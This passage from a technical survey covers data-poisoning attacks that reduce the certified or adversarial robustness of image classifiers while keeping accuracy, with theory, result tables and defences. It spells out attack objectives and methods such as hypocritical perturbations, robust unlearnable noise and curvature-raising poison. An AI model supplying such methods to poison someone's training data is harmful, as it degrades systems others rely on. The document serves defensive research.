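The attack's purpose is to reduce certified robustness rather than to cause wrong predictions, which might suggest that accuracy survives. For ships it plainly doesn't: the poisoned model gets almost three-quarters of them wrong or abstains. Because ACR counts these images as zero, some of its fall comes from lost accuracy. The two effects separate easily, since

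$$\text{ACR} = \text{ACA} \times (\text{average radius of the correctly labelled images})$$

Dividing ACR by ACA gives the last column of this table.

| Experiment | ACR | ACA | Average radius when correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clouds, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.405 → 0.359 | 90% → 88% | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| MNIST digit 8, SmoothAdv | 0.896 → 0.672 | 99.2% → 93.2% | 0.90 → 0.72 |
| CIFAR-10 ship, Gaussian augmentation, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 0.521 → 0.059 | 85.8% → 26.8% | 0.61 → 0.22 |

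For ships, the number of correct labels fell by a factor of 3.2, and the average radius of the images that were still correct fell by a factor of 2.8. Together, these losses account for the ninefold fall in ACR. On MNIST, accuracy fell by 6% of its former value and the average radius by 20%, so most of the damage was to robustness.

The last column probably understates the loss of robustness, because it compares all the images the clean model got right with the smaller set the poisoned model got right. Images near the decision boundary are the most likely to lose their correct label, so those that remain probably had larger radii than average before poisoning. Comparing the same images before and after poisoning would avoid this problem, but the published averages don't allow it.

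They also do not show what happened to the other nine classes in the same model. The experiments on other classes each targeted a different class and again measured only that class. If accuracy on the untouched classes stayed the same, overall accuracy would fall by about 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 points on MNIST. Images that the model no longer classifies as ships must receive another label or none, and the linear example suggests that the neighbouring classes might gain accuracy.

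On these figures, the CIFAR-10 attack doesn't preserve accuracy within any reasonable tolerance. The MNIST attack might pass a one-point test of overall accuracy, but it fails a one-point test on each class by a wide margin. Nothing in the objective prevents this loss of accuracy. Once an image's radius reaches zero, the next small shift of the boundary changes its label, and an attacker who only wants a small ACR has no reason to stop just before that point. Adding a term that protects accuracy, which Mehra and colleagues didn't test, would probably make the attack weaker but harder to notice.

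### Why the certificate remains valid

Poisoning doesn't invalidate these certificates. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any classifier $f$, however it was trained. The procedure runs noisy copies of the input through the victim's network, poisoned or not, and computes the radius from the votes. If poisoning has lowered the winning class's share of the votes from 0.99 to 0.80, the procedure finds a share near 0.80 and returns a smaller radius. Each certificate still has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

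The victim's certificates are still correct, but they guarantee a smaller radius because the model is less robust. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a radius of 0.61 corresponds to a vote of about 99% for the winning class, and a radius of 0.22 to a vote of about 81%. Someone who certifies a trusted set of clean ships will see the small radii, but without a clean model for comparison, they may conclude that ships are a difficult class.

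A model's certified radius can shrink without the model becoming easier to fool, because $r(x)$ may be much larger than its guaranteed minimum. Mehra and colleagues therefore also ran a standard search for adversarial examples against the smoothed classifiers and recorded how large a disturbance it needed. The poison reduced that size too, so it also made the classifiers easier to fool with this search.

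The certificate also guarantees only that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If the poisoned model classifies a large majority of the noisy copies of a ship photograph as "truck", the procedure will certify "truck" with a large radius. Researchers can count that radius as zero because they know the true label, but a user who submits a new photograph doesn't know it.

### Later work

Mehra and colleagues published the attack at a conference in 2021, with tests on two datasets of small images. No one appears to have replicated it independently or tried it on a larger dataset such as ImageNet, although randomized smoothing itself works there.

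A related attack reduces certified robustness only when the attacker triggers it. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies systems that certify each prediction as it is made and hand uncertified cases to a fallback, such as a human operator. The attacker plants a backdoor that makes certification fail on inputs with a chosen trigger, even if the predicted label is right, and can then overload the fallback. They can do this by controlling the training or only by adding poisoned examples to the data. Adding 1% of poisoned data cut the share of predictions that could be certified by up to 95 percentage points.

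Those experiments used certifiers that compute bounds on the network's output one layer at a time, not randomized smoothing, so they don't replicate the attack on the radius. They do show that an attacker who can also alter the finished model's inputs can succeed with a smaller share of altered data. This backdoor is also harder to find in advance, because certifying a clean test set can reveal that ships have small radii but not a weakness that appears only with the signal.

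*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the measure itself, showing that ACR depends mostly on easy inputs. With $\sigma = 1$, raising an input's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to ACR as raising another input's radius from 0 to 0.76, while an increase that leaves the vote share below 0.5 adds nothing. Sun, Mao and colleagues prove that even a classifier that always predicts the same class can have an arbitrarily large ACR, given enough noisy copies. On CIFAR-10, they found that the training methods with the best ACR did worse than Gaussian augmentation on hard images.

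This matters for poisoning because small changes in the vote can cause a large fall in ACR. At $\sigma = 0.25$, an image whose share drops from 0.9999 to 0.99 loses 0.35 of its radius, which is more than a third, although 99 of every 100 noisy copies still get the right label. The fall for ships is too large to explain this way, since most of them lost their correct label. On MNIST, where the average radius stayed high, small changes in the vote could account for much of the loss. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of vote shares over the test set instead of ACR. Comparing those distributions before and after poisoning would show how many images lost their correct label and how many kept it with a smaller majority.

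Defences against the attack have had little testing. Mehra and colleagues tried weight regularization, which penalises large parameters and which earlier work had found useful against poisoning. For digit 8 with Gaussian augmentation and $\sigma = 0.5$, they obtained these ACR values:

| Strength of the penalty | Clean data | Poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48 | 0.73 |
| 0.0001 | 1.49 | 0.62 |
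| 0.01 | 1.29 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The strongest penalty itself removes most of the radius that the attacker would have taken, which is why the poison looks almost harmless. Under attack, the victim did at least as well with no penalty as with any penalty tested.

Cleaning the training images before use may be more promising. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) describes a defence that removes small disturbances from the training data with an image-denoising model and then trains as usual. It guarantees a level of accuracy despite bounded changes to the training images. The attack on the radius relies on such changes, so denoising could plausibly weaken it, but the guarantee doesn't cover the certified radius. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) likewise extends randomized smoothing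 to guarantees against poisoning, whereas this attack erodes guarantees about test inputs. Lorenz and colleagues adapted existing backdoor defences to their own attack and found little or no effect.

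## Adversarial training: data that removes its benefit

Adversarial training is one of the most popular ways to make a network robust without a certificate. Researchers had also recommended it as a defence against poisoning, because networks trained this way on poisoned images often keep most of their clean accuracy. Earlier studies had hardly examined whether these networks also stay robust. Tao and colleagues tested this and found that their poison raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy.

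### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training reduces the loss on each training image as it stands. Adversarial training reduces the adversarial risk, which is the expected loss after the worst disturbance within a budget $\epsilon$:

$$R_\epsilon(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on a single example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls this quantity robust risk and explains that minimising it requires the model to be correct throughout a neighbourhood of each point.

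In practice, developers minimise the average worst-case loss over the training examples. For each batch of images, they search for the disturbance that raises the loss most, then adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the disturbed images. The defence budget, $\epsilon_d$, limits the size of the disturbance. It is separate from the poisoner's budget, although experiments often set both to 8/255.

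The formula for robust accuracy is like the one for clean accuracy, except that an input counts only if its label stays correct under every disturbance within the budget:

$$\mathrm{RobAcc}_\epsilon(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{\hat{y}(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon\}$$

Nobody can check every disturbance of a photograph, so researchers attack the model and count the images that survive. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats:

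$$\delta^{(k)} = \Pi_\epsilon\big[\delta^{(k-1)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\, \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta^{(k-1)},\, y)\big]$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ cuts the disturbance back to within the limit $\epsilon$. PGD-20 takes 20 steps. Developers use the same procedure to find disturbances during training. AutoAttack is a stricter test that runs several different attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail.

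When Tao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially on clean data, it scored 50.6% against PGD-20 and 47.0% against AutoAttack. The same type of network scored 0% against PGD-20 after ordinary training. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Both attacks search for adversarial examples and can miss some, so these scores are only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

### Useful features that break easily

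A common explanation for this trade-off divides the features a network learns into robust and non-robust ones. A feature is anything computed from the input that helps predict the label. A robust feature still helps after the worst disturbance within the budget, while a non-robust feature helps on undisturbed inputs but can point to the wrong class after a small disturbance. In a photo of a cat, the outline of the ears might be robust, while a faint pixel pattern that people don't notice might not be.

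Ordinary training uses both robust and non-robust features because both reduce errors. Adversarial training discards non-robust features because the worst-case perturbations it searches for make them evidence against the correct label. The network becomes more robust but loses some useful information, so its clean accuracy falls.

Tao and colleagues study the distinction in a simple model adapted from earlier research. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature has average $y$, and $d$ weak features each have average $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is much smaller than 1. All of them carry independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$:

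$$x_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2), \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, \sigma^2)$$

Let $\eta = 0.1$, $d = 300$ and $\sigma = 1/3$, and suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to $\epsilon = 0.2$. The attacker can then reverse the sign of a weak feature's average, from 0.1 to −0.1, but can only lower the strong feature's average from 1 to 0.8.

The robust classifier ignores the weak features and uses the sign of $x_1$ as its prediction. For a positive example, the average of $x_1$ is three standard deviations above zero, so clean accuracy is about 99.9%. The worst disturbance lowers that average to 2.4 standard deviations, which gives a robust accuracy of 99.2%.

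The natural classifier, which is the most accurate one on undisturbed data, gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.1. A positive example has an average score of $1 + 300 \times 0.1^2 = 4$ with a standard deviation of 0.67, so clean accuracy is nearly 100%. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.2 lowers the score by $0.2 \times (1 + 300 \times 0.1) = 6.2$. The average is then −2.2, which is 3.3 standard deviations below zero, so robust accuracy is about 0.05%. Tao and colleagues derive a simpler upper bound of 0.2% by ignoring the change to the strong feature.

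Without poison, adversarial training finds the robust classifier. The attacker's aim is to make it find the natural one.

### Why making the data easier does the damage

Tao and colleagues call their attack a stability attack. In the bilevel problem, the victim's inner problem is adversarial training and the attacker's objective is adversarial risk:

$$\max_{\tilde{D} \in \mathcal{T}(D)} R_\epsilon(\tilde{\theta}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{\theta} \in \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon_d} \ell(\theta;\, \tilde{x}_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

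The objective has no term that protects clean accuracy. It is also too hard to solve directly for a neural network, so Tao and colleagues compare two simpler clean-label ways to choose the changes. One changes each training image to raise a separate model's loss, making the image harder to classify, while the other lowers that loss, making it easier. They call the second kind of change hypocritical because it looks helpful.

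In the Gaussian model, shifting every feature away from its label by $\epsilon$ makes the data harder, and shifting every feature towards its label makes it easier. The table below shows the effect on a weak feature, with the defence budget also set to 0.2. The last two columns give the feature's average contribution to a correct prediction, per unit of weight, after the victim searches for the worst disturbance.

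| Training data | Average of a weak feature | With a positive weight | With a negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Shifted away from the label | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Shifted towards the label | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

By Theorem 1, the shift away from the label is harmless if it is moderate, between $\eta/2$ and 1/2. The search can make a weak feature count against the correct label whichever sign the victim gives its weight. The best weight is therefore zero, and the victim learns the robust classifier, as it does on clean data.

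By Theorem 2, a victim who trains adversarially on data shifted towards the label ends up with the natural classifier. The poison raises the averages of the strong and weak features from 1 and 0.1 to 1.2 and 0.3, and the victim's search for adversarial examples lowers them by 0.2, back to 1 and 0.1. Adversarial training on the poisoned data is then the same problem as ordinary training on clean data, with the same solution. In the example, robust accuracy falls from 99.2% to 0.05%, while clean accuracy rises slightly.

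By Theorem 3, the defence budget needed against this shift is $\epsilon + \eta$, or 0.3 in the example, because the search has to bring the average of a weak feature down to zero. With any smaller budget, the victim still relies on all 300 weak features, though less as the budget grows. The same arithmetic gives a robust accuracy of about 4% with a budget of 0.25, 66% with 0.28 and 99.2% with 0.3.

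These three theorems apply only to linear classifiers and the Gaussian model. Theorem 4 covers any data and any poison within the budget $\epsilon$, and states that a defence budget of $2\epsilon$ is sufficient. Suppose the poison moved an image from $x$ to $x + p$. The victim searches all points within $2\epsilon$ of $x + p$. Since $p$ is no longer than $\epsilon$, that region contains every point within $\epsilon$ of the original image. The worst loss that the victim finds is therefore at least as high as the worst loss near the original:

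$$\max_{\|\delta\| \leq 2\epsilon} \ell(\theta;\, x+p+\delta,\, y) \;\geq\; \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \ell(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

A model with a low loss on the left side of the inequality must also have a low loss on the right. The theorem does not guarantee that the victim will find such a model. A large budget makes training harder, and if the left-hand loss stays high, the inequality guarantees little about the right-hand loss. The inequality also covers only the training images, so robustness on new images depends on how well the model generalises.

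The argument extends to other budgets. If the defence budget is $\epsilon_d$ and the poison's is $\epsilon$, a search within $\epsilon_d$ of the poisoned image covers everything within $\epsilon_d - \epsilon$ of the original. When the budgets are equal, the search includes the original image but not necessarily anything around it. The victim's loss then still penalises mistakes on the original images, which protects clean accuracy, but the poison can remove the penalty for mistakes nearby. When the defence budget is smaller than the poison's, the search may exclude even the original image, so clean accuracy loses that protection.

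### Results on images

In their main experiments, Tao and colleagues changed every training image by at most 8/255 and trained the victim with a defence budget of 8/255. They chose the changes using a model that had undergone mild adversarial training. This worked better than using an ordinary model, probably because features that survive a small disturbance are harder for the victim's search to cancel. The results below are averages of three runs. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, CIFAR-100 is a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes.

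| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.17% → 88.07% | 46.99% → 35.44% |
| SVHN | 93.95% → 96.06% | 50.50% → 35.43% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.15% → 62.22% | 24.30% → 18.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.34% → 55.92% | 18.54% → 12.53% |

On CIFAR-10 the standard deviations were about one point or less, so both changes are much larger than the variation between runs. The change in robust accuracy understates the loss of robustness, because the poisoned model classifies more images correctly before any attack. Of the images each model labels correctly without an attack, the clean model still labels 57% correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 40% for the poisoned model.

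The damage is far smaller than in the Gaussian example, where robustness disappears. Real images have features of many strengths, and a network trained on the poisoned data evidently still learns some robust features.

Four earlier poisons, all designed to ruin clean accuracy under ordinary training, lowered AutoAttack accuracy by at most 2.2 points in the same test, and one raised it slightly. So adversarial training resists much of the existing poison. The hypocritical changes also lowered PGD-20 accuracy by 12 to 14 points on each of five networks with designs different from the one used to create them. Tao and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether every class gained.

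They also tested the explanation directly. They gave CIFAR-10 images random new classes and perturbed each image slightly to make a chosen model favour its new class. The new labels look wrong to a person, so a new network trained on these pairs can do well on ordinary test images only by using the chosen model's non-robust features. The new network's test accuracy was 27.5% when the chosen model had learned from clean data and 56.8% when it had learned from poisoned data, compared with 10% for guessing. This is strong evidence that the poison made the chosen model rely more on non-robust features.

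Under ordinary training, the same images lowered clean accuracy by 18 points. A developer who trains an ordinary model for comparison and tests it on trusted images would probably notice the drop, since CIFAR-10 models normally do much better. PGD-20 accuracy was 0% with or without the poison, so the poison had no robustness to remove by that measure. However, *Deferred Poisoning* (2024) makes ordinarily trained models more fragile by other measures.

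The Gaussian model doesn't explain this drop. In that model, ordinary training on the poisoned data would give the weak features too much weight, but clean accuracy would still be almost 100%. Some researchers attribute such losses to shortcuts, where the network learns the added pattern, which is missing from the test images.

### Other attacks on adversarial training

Other researchers have attacked adversarial training to stop companies from using people's photos without permission. They want to publish images, often called unlearnable examples, that look normal but are useless as training data. An early method adds error-minimizing noise, which lowers the training loss so far that the network has little left to learn. Adversarial training counteracts this noise because its search for the worst-case perturbation raises the loss again.

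Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, designed robust error-minimizing noise (REM) to survive this search. For each image they look for the change that minimises the loss remaining after the victim's worst disturbance:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \; \min_{\|p_i\| \leq \epsilon} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \leq \epsilon_d} \ell(\theta;\, x_i + p_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

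"Robust Unlearnable Examples" notes that the poison's perturbation budget must exceed the victim's. Otherwise the victim's search for adversarial perturbations can cancel the poison, and the loss can't fall below the loss on the original image. With a budget of 8/255 for the poison and 4/255 for the victim, the paper's robust error-minimizing noise (REM) lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.5% to 48.2%, while earlier error-minimizing noise lowered it only to 88.6%.

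Fu and colleagues didn't measure robust accuracy, but Tao and colleagues tested REM with a defence budget of 8/255 and found that it behaved much like their own attack. Clean accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.6%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.0% to 33.1%. REM can therefore greatly reduce clean accuracy or improve it, depending on the defence budget, which only the victim controls.

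Wang, Wang and Wang (2021), in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, use a much larger poison budget of 32/255. Their method, ADVIN, adds robust features of a different class to every image, and each class always receives features from the same other class. The network might learn, for example, to recognise "ship" by the features of a truck, and then fail on ordinary ships. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 56.5% and PGD-20 accuracy from 51.7% to 0.57%. Robust accuracy on the poisoned training images was above 95%, compared with about 70% in training on clean data, so the model would have looked exceptionally robust during training.

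Wang and colleagues argue that a poison needs robust features to defeat adversarial training, while the attack by Tao and colleagues strengthens non-robust ones. The two attacks need different features because they have different aims. Wang and colleagues want to teach the network a false link between features and labels, so the features they use must survive the victim's search for adversarial perturbations. The attack by Tao and colleagues is meant to lower robustness, so it only has to keep that search from eliminating non-robust features already in the data.

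*Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2023) puts a small visible sticker on every training image. The sticker covers 3% of the pixels and can change them by any amount, so a victim whose adversarial training searches only small changes can't remove it. With a defence budget of 8/255, clean accuracy fell from 81.5% to 63.7% and robust accuracy from 50.5% to 38.4%.

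Zhang and colleagues also tested REM over a range of defence budgets. The table combines their CIFAR-10 results with those for ADVIN. Robust accuracy is measured with PGD. The test budget equals the defence budget for REM and stickers but is fixed at 8/255 for ADVIN, so the rows show the effect of each attack but not which attack is stronger.

| Attack | Defence budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Did clean accuracy survive? |
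|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 4/255 | 88.8% → 51.4% | 67.2% → 31.9% | No |
| REM | 8/255 | 81.5% → 83.7% | 50.5% → 37.9% | Yes, it rose |
| REM | 12/255 | 72.3% → 74.1% | 40.0% → 37.0% | Yes, it rose |
| ADVIN | 8/255 | 85.1% → 56.5% | 51.7% → 0.6% | No |
| ADVIN | 16/255 | 67.9% → 67.4% | 52.5% → 44.3% | Yes, within one point |
| Stickers | 8/255 | 81.5% → 63.7% | 50.5% → 38.4% | No |

The REM rows fit the argument about budgets. At 4/255 the victim can't reach the original images and loses clean accuracy, while at 8/255 it can reach them and loses only robustness. The ADVIN result at 16/255 best fits the two-sided definition of an accuracy-preserving attack, since overall accuracy changed by only 0.6 points while robust accuracy fell by 8.3. The victim kept its accuracy in that case even though it couldn't necessarily reach the original images, so reaching them is not necessary for preserving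 accuracy.

The studies also measure accuracy at different points in training. Wang and colleagues report it at the end, while Zhang and colleagues report the best accuracy reached at any point, because networks trained on poisoned data can overfit badly later on. A victim who monitors accuracy on trusted images can stop training before that happens. Some of ADVIN's damage might disappear if it were also measured at the best point.

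Zhang and colleagues also ran a different kind of attack, aimed at a single test image. They altered 4% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The poison budget was 16/255 and the defence budget was 2/255. The model gave the image the attacker's label in 62.5% of runs with the type of network used to design the poison, but never with another type. The overall clean and robust accuracy curves were almost indistinguishable from those from training on clean data.

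In a similar test on Tiny-ImageNet with the other type of network, 0.5% of the training data was altered. The undisturbed image never received the attacker's label in ten runs, but in eight of them it did after a disturbance within 2/255. The poison therefore reduced robustness at one chosen point, an effect too small to change an average over the test set. An older poisoning method worked in five of ten runs in the same setting, and there is no figure for clean data, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from the new poison.

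### How much of the data the attacker needs

All of these experiments except the attack on single images altered the entire training set, which is realistic mainly for someone who releases their own dataset or protects their own photos. Tao and colleagues tested weaker attackers by replacing part of the poisoned CIFAR-10 set with clean images, then compared training on each mixture with training on only its clean images. The table gives PGD-20 accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets.

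| Clean share of the training set | Clean images only | Clean and poisoned images together |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 37.6% (88.1%) |
| 10% | 30.7% (63.9%) | 41.5% (87.5%) |
| 20% | 38.0% (71.0%) | 43.7% (88.3%) |
| 40% | 45.0% (77.1%) | 47.0% (86.5%) |
| 60% | 47.2% (80.3%) | 49.2% (85.3%) |
| 80% | 49.8% (81.6%) | 50.6% (82.7%) |
| 100% | 50.6% (82.2%) | – |

The effect shrinks quickly as the attacker's share of the images falls. An attacker who controls 60% of the images lowers robust accuracy by less than four points, and one who controls 20% has no measurable effect. The gain in clean accuracy also shrinks, so none of these mixtures leaves accuracy unchanged while greatly reducing robustness.

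Discarding the poisoned images would not help the victim. In every mixture tested, training on all the images gave better robust accuracy than training on the clean ones alone. The difference was almost 11 points when only 10% of the images were clean. The altered images still contain useful information, and losing most of the training set does more harm than the poison.

The other attacks weaken in the same way when 20% of the training data is clean. REM, with a defence budget of 4/255, left clean accuracy at 88.1%, close to the 89.5% that clean data alone would give. ADVIN left clean accuracy at 80.6% instead of 56.5%, and PGD-20 accuracy at 37.9% instead of 0.57%.

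### Defending with a larger budget

The theory suggests a simple defence, which is to train with a defence budget larger than the poison's. Tao and colleagues tried budgets between 8/255 and 16/255 on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images and got the best robustness at 14/255:

| Training data | Defence budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
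| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

Adversarial training with a budget 1.75 times the poison's restored all the lost robustness, with clean accuracy about two points below that of the clean model. In theory, a budget twice the poison's is always enough. Two other forms of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, recovered to a similar level with budgets of 12/255 and 14/255. Standard ways of varying the training images helped less. The best, blurring, brought AutoAttack accuracy to only 40.1%.

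Someone who uses this defence without knowing whether the data are poisoned risks losing a lot of accuracy. When Wang and colleagues raised the defence budget from 8/255 to 16/255 on clean data, clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 67.9%, and PGD-20 accuracy rose by less than one point. A larger budget does less harm on poisoned images because the poison has made them easier to classify. A developer who used 14/255 as a precaution on clean data would probably lose far more than two points.

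Choosing the budget is also difficult. Each trial requires a full run of adversarial training, and comparing the results requires clean test images. A held-out part of the poisoned dataset could mislead the developer, since its images have also become easier to classify. Tao and colleagues add that robust training with large budgets may need much more data. The guarantee of $2\epsilon$ also assumes that the victim knows $\epsilon$. Against ADVIN, it would require a defence budget of 64/255, but a budget of 32/255 already reduced clean accuracy to 34.5% when the training data was clean. The theorem gives no usable budget against stickers, because they have no limit per pixel.

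### Attacks and defences since 2025

Like REM, most recent attacks on adversarial training aim to lower clean accuracy. The strongest one considered here, from *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026), reduced an adversarially trained network's test accuracy to 25.0%, compared with 59.1% for REM. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy under adversarial training, 21.5% below the result on the original data. A user would notice either loss by testing the model on clean images.

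The poison in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) comes closer to preserving accuracy, though not by design. It lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88.3% to 78.2% when adversarial training used a budget of 2/255, but only from 80.6% to 79.3% at 8/255. Unlearnable data is usually judged by clean accuracy, and by that standard adversarial training at 8/255 almost defeats the poison. But REM and the hypocritical changes show that a model can recover its clean accuracy without recovering its robustness, so this standard is insufficient.

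*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) also found that with a defence budget of only 2/255, even older poisons not designed to withstand adversarial training remained effective. A developer who chooses a small budget to protect clean accuracy therefore gives up much of the protection against poisoning.

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) proves that, for kernel models, adversarial training weakens poisoning by making the output less sensitive in the directions the poison uses, with some loss of performance. It analyses repeated, mislabelled examples, so it does not contradict Theorem 2, which concerns correctly labelled images. It also notes that earlier studies of adversarial training against poisoning judged the defence by test accuracy.

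*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) considers training sets in which a small share of the examples contain nothing the network can learn from. Under the paper's assumptions, a network trained adversarially memorises the noise in these examples. Its robust error falls almost to zero on the training data but stays at about one half or higher on new data. No attacker is involved, but the gap resembles the one ADVIN produces and is another reason not to judge robustness by the training data.

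## Loss curvature: making ordinarily trained models more fragile

Most developers train on images without searching for worst-case disturbances to them. The resulting models have little robustness, but poisoned data can reduce it further. *Deferred Poisoning* introduced the Deferred Poisoning Attack in 2024 (the final version appeared in March 2026), which aims to do this without lowering clean accuracy. The attack targets the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss bends upwards as an input moves away from a training image.

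### Equal loss, different curvature

Two models can have the same loss on an image, and the same slope there, while one model's loss rises much faster when the image changes slightly. For a small disturbance $\delta$,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla_x \ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The middle term comes from the slope of the loss, and the last term comes from its curvature. $H$ is the Hessian matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope along feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ increases.

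With one input feature, $H$ is a single number, the curvature. Suppose two classifiers each give the correct label a probability of 90%. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative logarithm of that probability, so both have a loss of 0.105. Suppose also that the slope is zero for both, but the curvature is 2 for the first and 200 for the second. If the input moves by 0.1, the first model's loss rises by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.1^2 = 0.01$, and the probability of the correct label drops to 89%. The second model's loss rises by 1 and the probability drops to 33%, which changes the predicted label if there are only two classes.

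High curvature doesn't always mean low robustness. Tripling a binary classifier's logit doesn't move the decision boundary, but where the logit is 1 and has a slope of 1, it raises the curvature of the loss from 0.20 to 0.41. To show that an attack on curvature reduces robustness, researchers still have to measure the smallest disturbance that changes the predicted label.

### An objective that rewards curvature

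The attacker in *Deferred Poisoning* can alter every training image within a budget $\epsilon$ but doesn't know the victim's network or interfere with its training. To design the changes, the attacker trains a substitute model and solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,\tilde{x}} \; \ell(\theta; x, y) + \ell(\theta; \tilde{x}, y) - \mathrm{tr}(H^\top H) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{x}-x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

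where $H$ is the Hessian at the altered image $\tilde{x}$. The attacker alternates between two steps. The first trains the substitute on both the original and the altered images, so that its loss is low on both. The second holds the substitute fixed and adjusts the altered images so that their loss stays low while the curvature around them grows.

The quantity $\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H)$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $H$. It also equals the sum of the squares of the singular values, which are the sizes of the curvature along the matrix's main directions. The largest of $n$ squares is at least as big as their average, so

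$$\sigma_{\max}(H) \geq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H)}$$

Suppose a model has two features, with a curvature of 200 along one and 2 along the other. Then $\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H)$ is 40,004, and the bound guarantees a largest curvature of at least 141. Raising the sum of squares therefore raises the lower bound on the largest curvature. But for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the largest curvature can be up to 55 times the bound. Singular values also don't include the sign of the curvature, so a loss that bends steeply downwards would score as well as one that bends steeply upwards. *Deferred Poisoning* avoids this problem by assuming that the loss bends upwards in every direction near the image.

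Computing $H$ in full takes about eight seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, so the attackers replace the sum of squares with $\|Hv\|^2$ for a single direction $v$, which takes about 0.008 seconds. If $v$ is a random direction of length 1, this equals $\mathrm{tr}(H^\top H)/n$ on average, which is the sum of squares divided by $n$.

However, there is no proof that the victim's model will share the substitute's curvature if the attacker has altered the whole training set. The victim then trains only on altered images, with an ordinary loss that neither rewards curvature nor protects accuracy on the original images. The evidence that the victim's model becomes more fragile comes entirely from experiments.

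### Results on three datasets

The attackers designed the poison with VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and limited each change to 3/255, less than half the usual budget. The victim models used the VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 or DenseNet121 architecture.

The researchers measured robustness as the size of the smallest disturbance that changes the predicted label, as a percentage of the input's size, averaged over the validation images. They estimated it with PGD and two other attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every value by the same amount in a single step, and DeepFool looks for the shortest straight-line path to the decision boundary. Each table cell shows the result of clean training and then the result of poisoned training.

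| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet18 | 72% → 72% | 0.74 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.42 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet50 | 73% → 72% | 0.82 → 0.50 | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.23 → 0.07 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 74% → 73% | 0.75 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.42 | 0.24 → 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 1.86 → 0.58 | 0.94 → 0.50 | 1.19 → 0.32 |
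| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 81% → 76% | 1.62 → 0.79 | 1.01 → 0.57 | 1.24 → 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | 78% → 73% | 2.84 → 1.38 | 1.48 → 0.62 | 1.21 → 0.45 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 95% → 88% | 3.83 → 1.54 | 1.98 → 0.93 | 5.39 → 1.10 |
| SVHN, ResNet18 | 94% → 89% | 3.33 → 1.78 | 1.73 → 1.03 | 2.57 → 1.24 |
| SVHN, ResNet50 | 92% → 88% | 3.24 → 1.63 | 1.59 → 0.97 | 2.48 → 1.16 |

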